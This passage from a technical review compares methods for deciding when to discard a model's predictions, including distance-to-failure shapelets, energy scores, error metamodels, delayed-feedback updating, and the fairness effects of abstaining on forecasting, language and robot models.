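Another experiment by Shin and Kim suggests how much the results depend on the way distance is combined with confidence. They tested kernel PCA, which measures how far an image's features depart from the main patterns of variation across all classes. Multiplying confidence by a factor based on this measure, as its developers do with their own scores, lowered AUROC by 5.6 to 10.6 percentage points on four classifiers. With CANARY's weighted formula, the change ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 0.35, but six of the eight combinations still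 did worse than confidence alone. A careful combination limits the damage from an unsuitable distance but doesn't always prevent it, partly because the weight that works best on ordinary images may be wrong for shifted ones.

CANARY also had far more data. Gogulapati's reference set contained 86 to 98 correctly classified images per class, too few to have a 100th-closest neighbour, while ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class. Gogulapati had 76 errors with which to set the weights, whereas ViT-B/16 makes about 7,750 errors on the ImageNet validation images.

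The network probably matters too. Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18, a small network, from scratch on CIFAR-10. Shin and Kim tested a ResNet-18 and a wider network trained on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. On these networks, CANARY's distance alone had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.57, compared with about 0.75 on ViT features. For the ResNet-18, CANARY raised the AUROC on corrupted images from 0.7915 to 0.7959. For the wider network, it did worse than confidence on 14 of 75 test sets, though never by more than 0.0004. Gogulapati may therefore have chosen a network on which no distance would have helped much.

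Neither study changes these factors one at a time. Since Gogulapati saved the scores of every test image, an easy first step would be to combine the centroid distances with confidence using CANARY's formula. If the loss disappeared, the regression would be the main cause. For now, the evidence suggests that distance helps slightly on large pretrained classifiers, especially as Heng and Soh also found that adding Δ-KNN to the logit gap improved the ranking.

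### Language models and robots

A language model produces a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own feature vector. Earlier distance methods averaged these vectors over the whole answer and did worse than simple baselines at choosing which answers to withhold. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a Mahalanobis distance for every token and averages the distances. Averaging the vectors first can hide unusual tokens, because their deviations can cancel out. If two tokens lie at +3 and −3 on a feature whose normal value is 0, their average is 0, the normal value, even though both tokens are unusual.

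The reference average and covariance matrix come only from tokens in good answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues repeat the calculation for every layer of the model and compress the results into ten numbers. A linear regression then predicts the quality of the answer from these numbers. One version also uses the probability that the model assigned to the whole answer as an input. They tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets, including summarisation, mathematics and medical questions, and report substantial improvements over existing methods. Some of the improvement may come from training on labelled answers, which methods based on probability alone do not use, so the fairest comparison is with other methods that learn from the same labels.

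Distance also serves to monitor vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) include a distance score for comparison with their own methods:

$$s_t = d(h_t, H_{\text{succ}}) - d(h_t, H_{\text{fail}})$$

Here $h_t$ is the feature vector at step $t$, and the two sets contain feature vectors from successful and failed attempts. This is the same contrast between successes and failures as in Heng and Soh's Δ scores, with the sign reversed. The labels apply to whole attempts, which is a weakness. If a robot reaches for a cup correctly and then drops it, the correct reach also enters the failure set, much as ordinary shapes in failed windows can become shapelets. There are also many ways to compute the distance. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models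 Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a search over 26 versions that used validation attempts, not the unseen test tasks, to choose one.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) compares the Mahalanobis distance on last-layer features with two methods that train a neural network to estimate how typical the features are, using real-world robot tasks. It recommends the Mahalanobis distance as a good default because it needs no extra training and is much simpler to implement. These reasons support this way of measuring distance, but they don't show how much distance adds to other signs of error.

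One such signal uses only the robot's planned movements. Some models plan several movements ahead and make a new plan before finishing the old one. STAC, another method that *SAFE* includes for comparison, flags a likely failure when consecutive plans differ where they overlap. The same idea could apply to forecasting models. With a horizon of 96, two forecasts made one step apart cover 95 of the same future values, so a large difference between them on those values may be a warning that takes little compute and needs no stored patterns.

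### Interval width and learned energy scores

Many forecasters return only one value for each future step, with nothing equivalent to softmax confidence. Others also return quantiles. The gap between the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles is the width of an 80% interval, and a user can discard the forecasts with the widest intervals.

Michael and colleagues found large differences between models in how well such intervals match the outcomes. On traffic counts at a horizon of 1,800 steps, Moirai 2.0 had a calibration error of 0.56, not much better than the TimesFM result reported earlier. Toto's error was 0.07, and the errors of Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed below 0.06 at every horizon.

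Interval width helps in choosing which forecasts to discard if forecasts with wider intervals have larger errors. Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If a model made every interval half as wide as it should be, the intervals would miss too many outcomes, but the ranking by width would stay the same. Intervals of one constant width could contain exactly 80% of outcomes, as intended, and give no help in choosing which forecasts to discard.

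Energy scores are a learned alternative. In *The Time-Energy Model*, Brusokas, Tirupathi and colleagues (2025) add a network that learns how well a forecast fits its context. They report that discarding poorly fitting forecasts lowers the error by up to 49.1% across five forecasters and five datasets. In the later test by Xie and Alsinglawi, however, the method kept the worse half of the forecasts on one dataset.

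FiTEM adapts this approach to pretrained forecasters. Its added network computes an energy $E(X, Y)$ for a context $X$ and possible future values $Y$. The energy should be low when the two fit together. Training lowers the energy of the true outcomes and raises that of altered versions. To judge a forecast $\hat Y$, FiTEM adds small random changes $\epsilon_i$ and computes

$$E_{\text{agg}}(X,\hat Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(X,\hat Y+\epsilon_i) - E(X,\hat Y)$$

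If the forecast has an energy of 2 and the altered versions average 5, the difference is 3, and small changes tend to make the fit worse. A difference of 0.1 would mean that, according to the network, the forecast fits only slightly better than the altered versions. FiTEM then divides the scores into ranges, measures the average forecast error in each, and accepts ranges in order of increasing error until it reaches the target coverage.

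The added network makes up at most 2.8% of the combined parameters, and training usually takes 5 to 20 minutes. The results are uneven. With TimerXL left unchanged, the largest error reduction Brusokas and colleagues report is 56.4%, but that version kept only 5.1% of the forecasts. Another version reduced the error by 28.1% when it kept 41.8% of the forecasts, but by 21.9% when it kept 27.2%, so its average error was higher when it discarded more. With the older Timer model, one version kept 98.0% of the forecasts and raised the average error by 1.6%.

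An energy score can detect a forecast that doesn't suit its context, such as a flat line after a strong daily cycle, while the shapelet distance can't because it doesn't use the forecast. But FiTEM's network receives the context through the forecaster's encoder. If the encoder doesn't capture a pattern, the energy score probably won't reflect it either, whereas a distance computed on the raw series might.

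### Predicting the error from the recent series

The metamodel of Inácio and colleagues learns to predict error percentiles from past forecasts. For each past forecast $t$ of a series, its target is

$$u_t = \frac{\text{number of other forecasts with a smaller error}}{|T|+1}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of forecasts for that series. With nine forecasts, the best has a target of 0 and the worst has 0.8. The inputs are features such as trend, seasonality and complexity, computed over a recent window twice as long as the horizon, so a six-month forecast uses twelve months of history. The metamodel consists of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

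The data were monthly and quarterly series from the M3, M1 and Tourism collections. The forecasters, NHITS and KAN, were neural networks retrained as each series grew, so they were not frozen. The method would be easier to apply to a frozen model, because one model could make all the past forecasts.

On new forecasts from the collection used for training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual percentiles was 0.71 to 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For KAN on M1's monthly data it was 0.75, compared with 0.49 for the variability of recent errors and 0.21 for interval width. Overlap between training and test forecasts may have inflated the highest values. The M3 monthly collection yields about one forecast every three months, each covering six months, so neighbouring forecasts share roughly half their outcomes. If the last training forecast overlaps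 the test forecast in this way, the metamodel was trained on some of the outcomes used to test it.

Transfer to a different collection was weaker. Without any adaptation, the correlations fell, and the variability of recent errors occasionally gave a better ranking. Training further on 30% of the new collection's forecasts improved the correlation in every case. The next table uses adapted metamodels and gives the mean percentage error, as a fraction, after discarding about 20% of the NHITS forecasts:

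| Data | All forecasts | Interval width | Variability of recent errors | Metamodel | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism, monthly | 0.307 | 0.322 | 0.277 | 0.264 | 0.226 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 0.304 | 0.295 | 0.267 | 0.245 | 0.220 |
| M1, quarterly | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.050 |

Discarding predictions by interval width was worse than discarding them at random on the monthly tourism data and only slightly useful elsewhere. But these intervals came from the forecaster's recent errors, not from quantiles the model had learned, so the result doesn't rule out using interval width for Chronos-2 or TiRex.

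The variability of recent errors did surprisingly well for a signal that needs no training. On M1's quarterly data, the metamodel's advantage over it was not statistically significant. However, it lags, because an error is known only after the forecast horizon has passed. For the exchange-rate forecasts of Tomar and colleagues, the latest complete error would be more than three months old. The metamodel and the shapelet rule avoid this delay.

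The metamodel's target, the percentile of each error within its series, makes easy and hard series comparable but hides the size of the errors. Suppose the errors on one series range from 1% to 2% and those on another from 10% to 50%. The best forecast for the second series is still worse than the worst for the first, yet its target percentile is near 0 while the other's is near 1. A user who wants the lowest average error across all series would need to convert the predicted percentiles back into error sizes.

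### Comparing shapelets with these signals

There seems to be no published test comparing shapelet distance with interval width, energy scores or an error predictor on the same forecasts. The closest evidence that distance adds something comes from Feng and colleagues, who found an advantage in combining their novelty and ambiguity tests, though this advantage may partly reflect lower coverage. Tomar and colleagues used TTM, which returns only single values, so a test that includes interval width would need a model that predicts quantiles.

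One could test whether the shapelets add information by training the metamodel of Inácio and colleagues twice, with and without the distance to each shapelet among its inputs. Features such as trend and variability may already capture a steep fall, and the distances would then make little difference. Another test would add shapelet distance to interval width or an energy score with a single weight, as CANARY does with confidence. This leaves fewer numbers to fit, which matters when failures are rare. The weight could also reveal when closeness to failure patterns predicts smaller errors rather than larger ones. On ETTh1, the best weight might be zero or even negative, because the windows closest to failure patterns had better forecasts than average.

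## What these rules miss

A rule that discards inputs close to past failures works only if failures recur in a similar form, their cause is visible in the input before the model makes its prediction, and the validation data contains the failures that will matter later. A rule that accepts only inputs close to past successes needs no examples of failure, but it too can detect only problems that are visible in the input.

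### The error peaks of January 2018

On the ETTh1 test data, the shapelet rule discarded the forecasts that produced the first two peaks in error over time but kept those that produced two others, at the start and end of January 2018. Tomar and colleagues consider it highly likely that the data had shifted between the validation and test periods, so that the old patterns no longer matched the new failures.

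The rule may have missed the failures of January 2018 because the validation period contained no winter. ETTh1 starts in July 2016, and researchers usually take the first twelve months for training, the next four for validation and the four after that for testing. Validation therefore runs from late June to late October 2017. The failures of January 2018 may have resembled those of January 2017, but that earlier month was in the training data, which the rule does not use.

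If so, part of the remedy is easy to apply. The zero-shot model's errors on the training split are as informative as its errors on the validation split, provided that the pretraining data did not include ETTh1. Patterns learned from both splits would cover a full year.

The drop percentage may also have contributed. With a 20% limit, a January window could resemble a failure pattern and still go unflagged because other windows matched failure patterns more closely. The distances from the January windows to their nearest shapelets would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report them.

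### Updating the patterns after deployment

Tomar and colleagues suggest future work on adaptive shapelets, which are patterns that the rule keeps learning as new data arrive. The outcome of a 96-hour forecast is fully known after four days, so in January 2018 an updated store could have included the failures from the start of the month well before the end of it. This would have helped only if the windows before the two peaks looked alike.

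An adaptive shapelet rule could find new failures using a rolling buffer of context windows, forecasts and outcomes. ORCA, the method in *Learning the Context of Errors* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), already keeps such a buffer to correct the forecasts of a frozen model that the user can reach only through an online service. It adds an entry only when the whole horizon has passed. Once per horizon, it trains a small linear model on the buffer, drawing recent entries more often.

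The delay can make updating harmful. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, tested methods that adjust forecasts as outcomes arrive, and made sure that no method used an outcome before it existed. The forecaster was PatchTST, with a horizon of 24 steps. The table gives the mean squared error when outcomes arrive as early as possible (after 24 steps) and when they arrive after 96:

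| Method | ETTm1, 24 steps | ETTm1, 96 steps | ETTh2, 24 steps | ETTh2, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| TAFAS | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| COSA | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.73 | 2.13 |
| RLS-Bank | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| ELF-mix | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.06 | 1.33 |

Every method helped on ETTm1, but on ETTh2, which drifts more, COSA and RLS-Bank did much worse than the unchanged model at the longer delay. ELF-mix avoided this because it weights its own forecasts by their recent errors and relies on the frozen model again when those forecasts get worse. An updated failure store could include a similar safeguard, such as reverting to the original patterns when the new ones stop predicting large errors.

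These methods change forecasts instead of discarding them, but a failure store depends on the same late outcomes. Any test of adaptive shapelets should therefore use outcomes only once they would be available. For one simple correction on ETTh2, Fentazi and colleagues found that the error was 110% higher with realistic timing than when updates could use outcomes before then.

Whether a delay matters depends on how long the information stays useful. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study prediction intervals that widen after a miss and narrow after a hit. They divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. If a disturbance fades within a day, a four-day delay gives a ratio of 4, and the feedback arrives too late to be useful. If the disturbance lasts two months, the ratio is about 0.07. In their simulations, the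 ratio explained performance well when errors faded steadily, but less well when calm and volatile periods alternated.

Their update rule is

$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that the intervals may miss, $\alpha_t$ the current setting, $\tau$ the delay, $\gamma$ the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, each miss lowers the setting by 0.018. For forecasts 96 hours ahead, the rule amounts to 96 separate sequences that each update every four days. Five misses in a row would lower one sequence from 10% to 1%, but this would take about 20 days. (The recent errors that determine the interval's width provide a second way to adapt, also with a delay.)

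Delayed labels also weaken formal guarantees. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), the error terms grow in proportion to the longest delay. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that late labels can leave a guarantee intact, but only if the delay is unrelated to the outcomes. This condition would fail in a hospital where difficult cases took longer to diagnose.

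Updating can also add noise to the store. Suppose 2% of forecasts fail for reasons unrelated to their context windows. After 1,000 forecasts, the store would contain 20 ordinary windows labelled as failures, and the rule would begin to discard good forecasts made from similar windows. Dai and colleagues chose a linear model for ORCA because forecast errors are noisy and a more flexible model could overfit them. A similar precaution for a failure store would be to add a pattern only after forecasts from similar windows, excluding those used to create the pattern, have shown above-average errors.

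Human labels can reduce the noise. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference store to detect diseases that a frozen medical image classifier was not trained on. A physician labels at most 5% of incoming images, mostly borderline ones. The method stores the feature vectors of these images in two lists, one for known diseases and one for unknown diseases, then raises or lowers the scores of later images according to their similarity to each list.

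With this store, the share of unknown-disease images that the system accepted fell from 72.63% to 60.26%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of images of known diseases. When the software supplied the labels itself, the share fell only to 70.39%. Ye and colleagues warn that automatic updating can accumulate errors, since a wrong label affects later decisions. But their experiment used benchmark labels, available immediately, in place of physicians' answers. The gain also came almost entirely from two of the four datasets, and on the other two the share fell by two percentage points or less.

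Someone also has to check accepted predictions, because reviewing only the discarded ones won't reveal the failures the rule missed. *ASAT* (2025) therefore requests a label for every input it flags as unfamiliar and for a random share of the rest. With a 2% share, each missed failure found in the sample represents about 50 overall. Forecasts are easier to check because their outcomes usually become known whether or not the rule accepted them. The exception is a forecast that changes the outcome, as when an operator cuts demand to avoid a predicted shortage.

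### Failures without warning

In the exchange-rate example, the input does contain a warning, a steep fall before the spike. The fall lies inside the context window, so a rule can recognise it if it recurs.

A central bank might keep its currency steady for years and then abandon the policy overnight. The window before the announcement looks like hundreds of earlier windows that led to good forecasts. If 199 of 200 such windows lead to an error of 1 and the other leads to an error of 50, the average error is only 1.245. A rule that uses only the window must treat identical windows the same way, so it can avoid the large error only by discarding all 200 forecasts.

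No choice of distance or reference pattern can remove this limit. It also applies to ORCA, which assumes that errors depend on the context and the forecast. Its linear model estimates the average error given both, so it cannot predict errors caused by a shock unrelated to either. Rabanser identifies five sources of the gap between a real selection rule and one with perfect hindsight. One of them is Bayes error, which remains because the input does not fully determine the outcome.

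Feng and colleagues found that error fell more slowly as they discarded more forecasts, and suggest that the remaining errors were mostly inherent to the model. Some of those errors may have had no warning sign in the input. But error would also fall more slowly if the rule had already removed most of the unusually bad forecasts, so this slowdown alone can't show how many failures were undetectable.

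A long horizon makes warnings less useful. Suppose the first signs of a currency crisis appear ten days before a sudden jump. With daily forecasts and a horizon of 96 days, the jump falls within the horizon of 96 forecasts. Only the last ten have any of these signs in their context window. The other 86 are made too early for a pattern to match.

Adding inputs such as a calendar of public holidays and central-bank meetings, or a weather forecast that shows a coming heatwave, can reveal some causes of error. The selection rule could use these inputs even if the forecaster cannot, but it would need a way to combine them with the distance. Distance scores are also not designed to withstand inputs that someone has crafted to look ordinary.

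### Failures missing from the validation data

A failure can recur and give a clear warning, yet be absent from the validation data because it is rare. If a failure type affects one window in 500, the probability that 500 independent validation examples contain none is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^{500} \approx 0.37$$

The user needs 1,497 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing the type at least once. One example is a poor basis for a pattern, and a 95% chance of seeing at least five requires about 4,600 examples.

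Rare types of failure can add up. Suppose there are 20 types, each affecting one window in 500 with no overlap, so that 4% of all forecasts fail. A validation set of 500 examples would miss about seven types on average. Even a rule that recognised every type in that set would therefore miss more than a third of later failures.

Real validation sets are usually much less informative than this because their windows overlap. Four months of hourly data contain 2,880 values, or 30 non-overlapping horizons of 96 values each. If these count as 30 independent examples, a failure that affects one in 500 examples will be absent from the set 94% of the time.

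Some failures also occur only at certain times of year. A validation period from June to October won't contain a failure that occurs only in frost, however many windows it yields. The period should cover at least one full cycle of whatever drives the series, which for electricity demand usually means a year. If no record is that long, failures on similar series could help. An operator with 50 transformers could pool their failures, but would have to check that a pattern from one transformer predicts large errors on another. Novelty rejection is a further safeguard.

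### Forecasts missing when people need them

Even when the rule is right to discard a forecast, it leaves people without one, and bad forecasts tend to cluster in the weeks when people most want to know what will happen. In the exchange-rate test, for example, the rule discarded forecasts during a cluster of error peaks in 2016.

A rule with 80% average coverage can still leave long gaps. A company that makes one forecast a day and discards 20% of them discards 73 a year. If these are spread evenly, it goes without a forecast about every fifth day, but if they all fall in one volatile period, it has no forecasts for more than ten weeks. A report on a selection rule should include the longest run of discards and the coverage in volatile periods as well as the average coverage.

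Whether silence is better than a bad forecast depends on the alternative. Let $b_i$ be the error of whatever replaces forecast $i$ after a discard. The average error of the whole system is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s_i e_i + (1-s_i)b_i\big]$$

where $e_i$ is the model's error and $s_i$ is 1 if the rule accepts the forecast. In the invented example with ten forecasts, the average error was 5.0 and the two worst forecasts had errors of 20 and 9. Suppose the replacement always has an error of 12. Replacing only the worst forecast lowers the system's average to 4.2, but replacing both gives 4.5. The second discard correctly identifies the second-worst forecast and still makes the system worse.

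### An uneven burden

The gaps can also fall unevenly on different groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that discarding uncertain predictions can improve average accuracy while widening the differences between groups. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
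| Wrong | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 130 (13%) |
| Accepted by the rule | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Wrong among those accepted | 20 (2.7%) | 25 (50%) | 45 (5.6%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but group B loses half of its predictions, and the remaining ones are less accurate on average than the group's full set was. The rule looks successful if you read only the right-hand column.

Later work found such differences in practice. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested a rule that rejects uncertain predictions of income. Among the predictions the rule accepted, the false-negative rate (the share of actual high earners that the classifier missed) differed by as much as 0.4 between groups, with the largest gap between white men and Black women. A rule that also checked for unfair treatment made the rates nearly equal when it could reject more predictions.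 *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes such disparities to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict pupils' answers to mathematics questions. At 80% coverage, the rule discarded 19–22% of predictions for each gender group, but 15–18% for pupils in Years 5–8 and 22–29% for those in Years 9–11. The paper suggests this is because older pupils face harder questions. That may justify the difference, but older pupils still receive fewer predictions. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that most fairness checks compare only broad groups and can overlook smaller ones.

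These studies used model uncertainty, so the size of the effect for distance rules is unknown. Its direction probably depends on whether the store holds successes or failures. If a group contributes few examples, a success rule may discard its good predictions as unfamiliar, while a failure rule may accept its bad predictions because their patterns were never stored. In forecasting, such a group might be customers in a small town or recently opened shops.

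*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found that selection can work well when the model is equally accurate for every group before any predictions are discarded. A user who can't retrain the model can't make it equally accurate across groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise coverage or selective risk, though usually not both, and each threshold needs enough calibration data from its group.

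### What to do after a discard

The cheapest replacement is a simpler forecast. Persistence repeats the last observed value, and a seasonal-naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, such as the same hour yesterday. Fentazi and colleagues give the errors of both alongside those of the frozen PatchTST:

| Dataset | Frozen model | Persistence | Seasonal-naive |
|---|---|---|---|
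| ETTm1 | 1.52 | 1.80 | 0.96 |
| ETTh2 | 1.37 | 1.12 | 1.48 |
| Weather | 0.66 | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| Electricity | 4.76 | 71.8 | 6.46 |
| Traffic | 0.41 | 2.57 | 0.78 |

A simple forecast had a lower error than the model on two of the five datasets, so a fallback can be better than the model. But these errors are averages over all forecasts, and a fallback would replace only the forecasts for windows that the rule discards. A user can compute both errors on the calibration windows that fall below the distance threshold. If the simple forecast is no better there, there is no reason to replace the model's forecast. The model in this test had trained on only a quarter of each series, so a large pretrained forecaster might be harder to beat.

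Asking a person makes sense when they know something the input doesn't show, such as a planned factory closure. Reviewers' decisions can also supply labels for updating the store. But if many forecasts are discarded at once, a tired reviewer may do no better than the model. None of the tests of forecast selection described here measured how accurate people were on the discarded cases.

The user can also keep the forecast and widen its interval. One way to set the width is to split the calibration forecasts by whether their windows are close to a failure pattern and measure the errors in each group. If 90% of errors are within 3 units for ordinary windows and within 8 for windows close to a pattern, a forecast of 100 would have a range of 97 to 103 in the first case and 92 to 108 in the second. The planner still has a forecast during a volatile period and can see that it is less certain.

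This approach also limits the damage from a bad pattern. If windows close to the pattern have no larger errors than the rest, as on ETTh1, their intervals will be no wider, and the user loses nothing by keeping the forecasts. But the approach requires enough calibration windows close to a pattern to estimate their errors, and these are often the scarcest.
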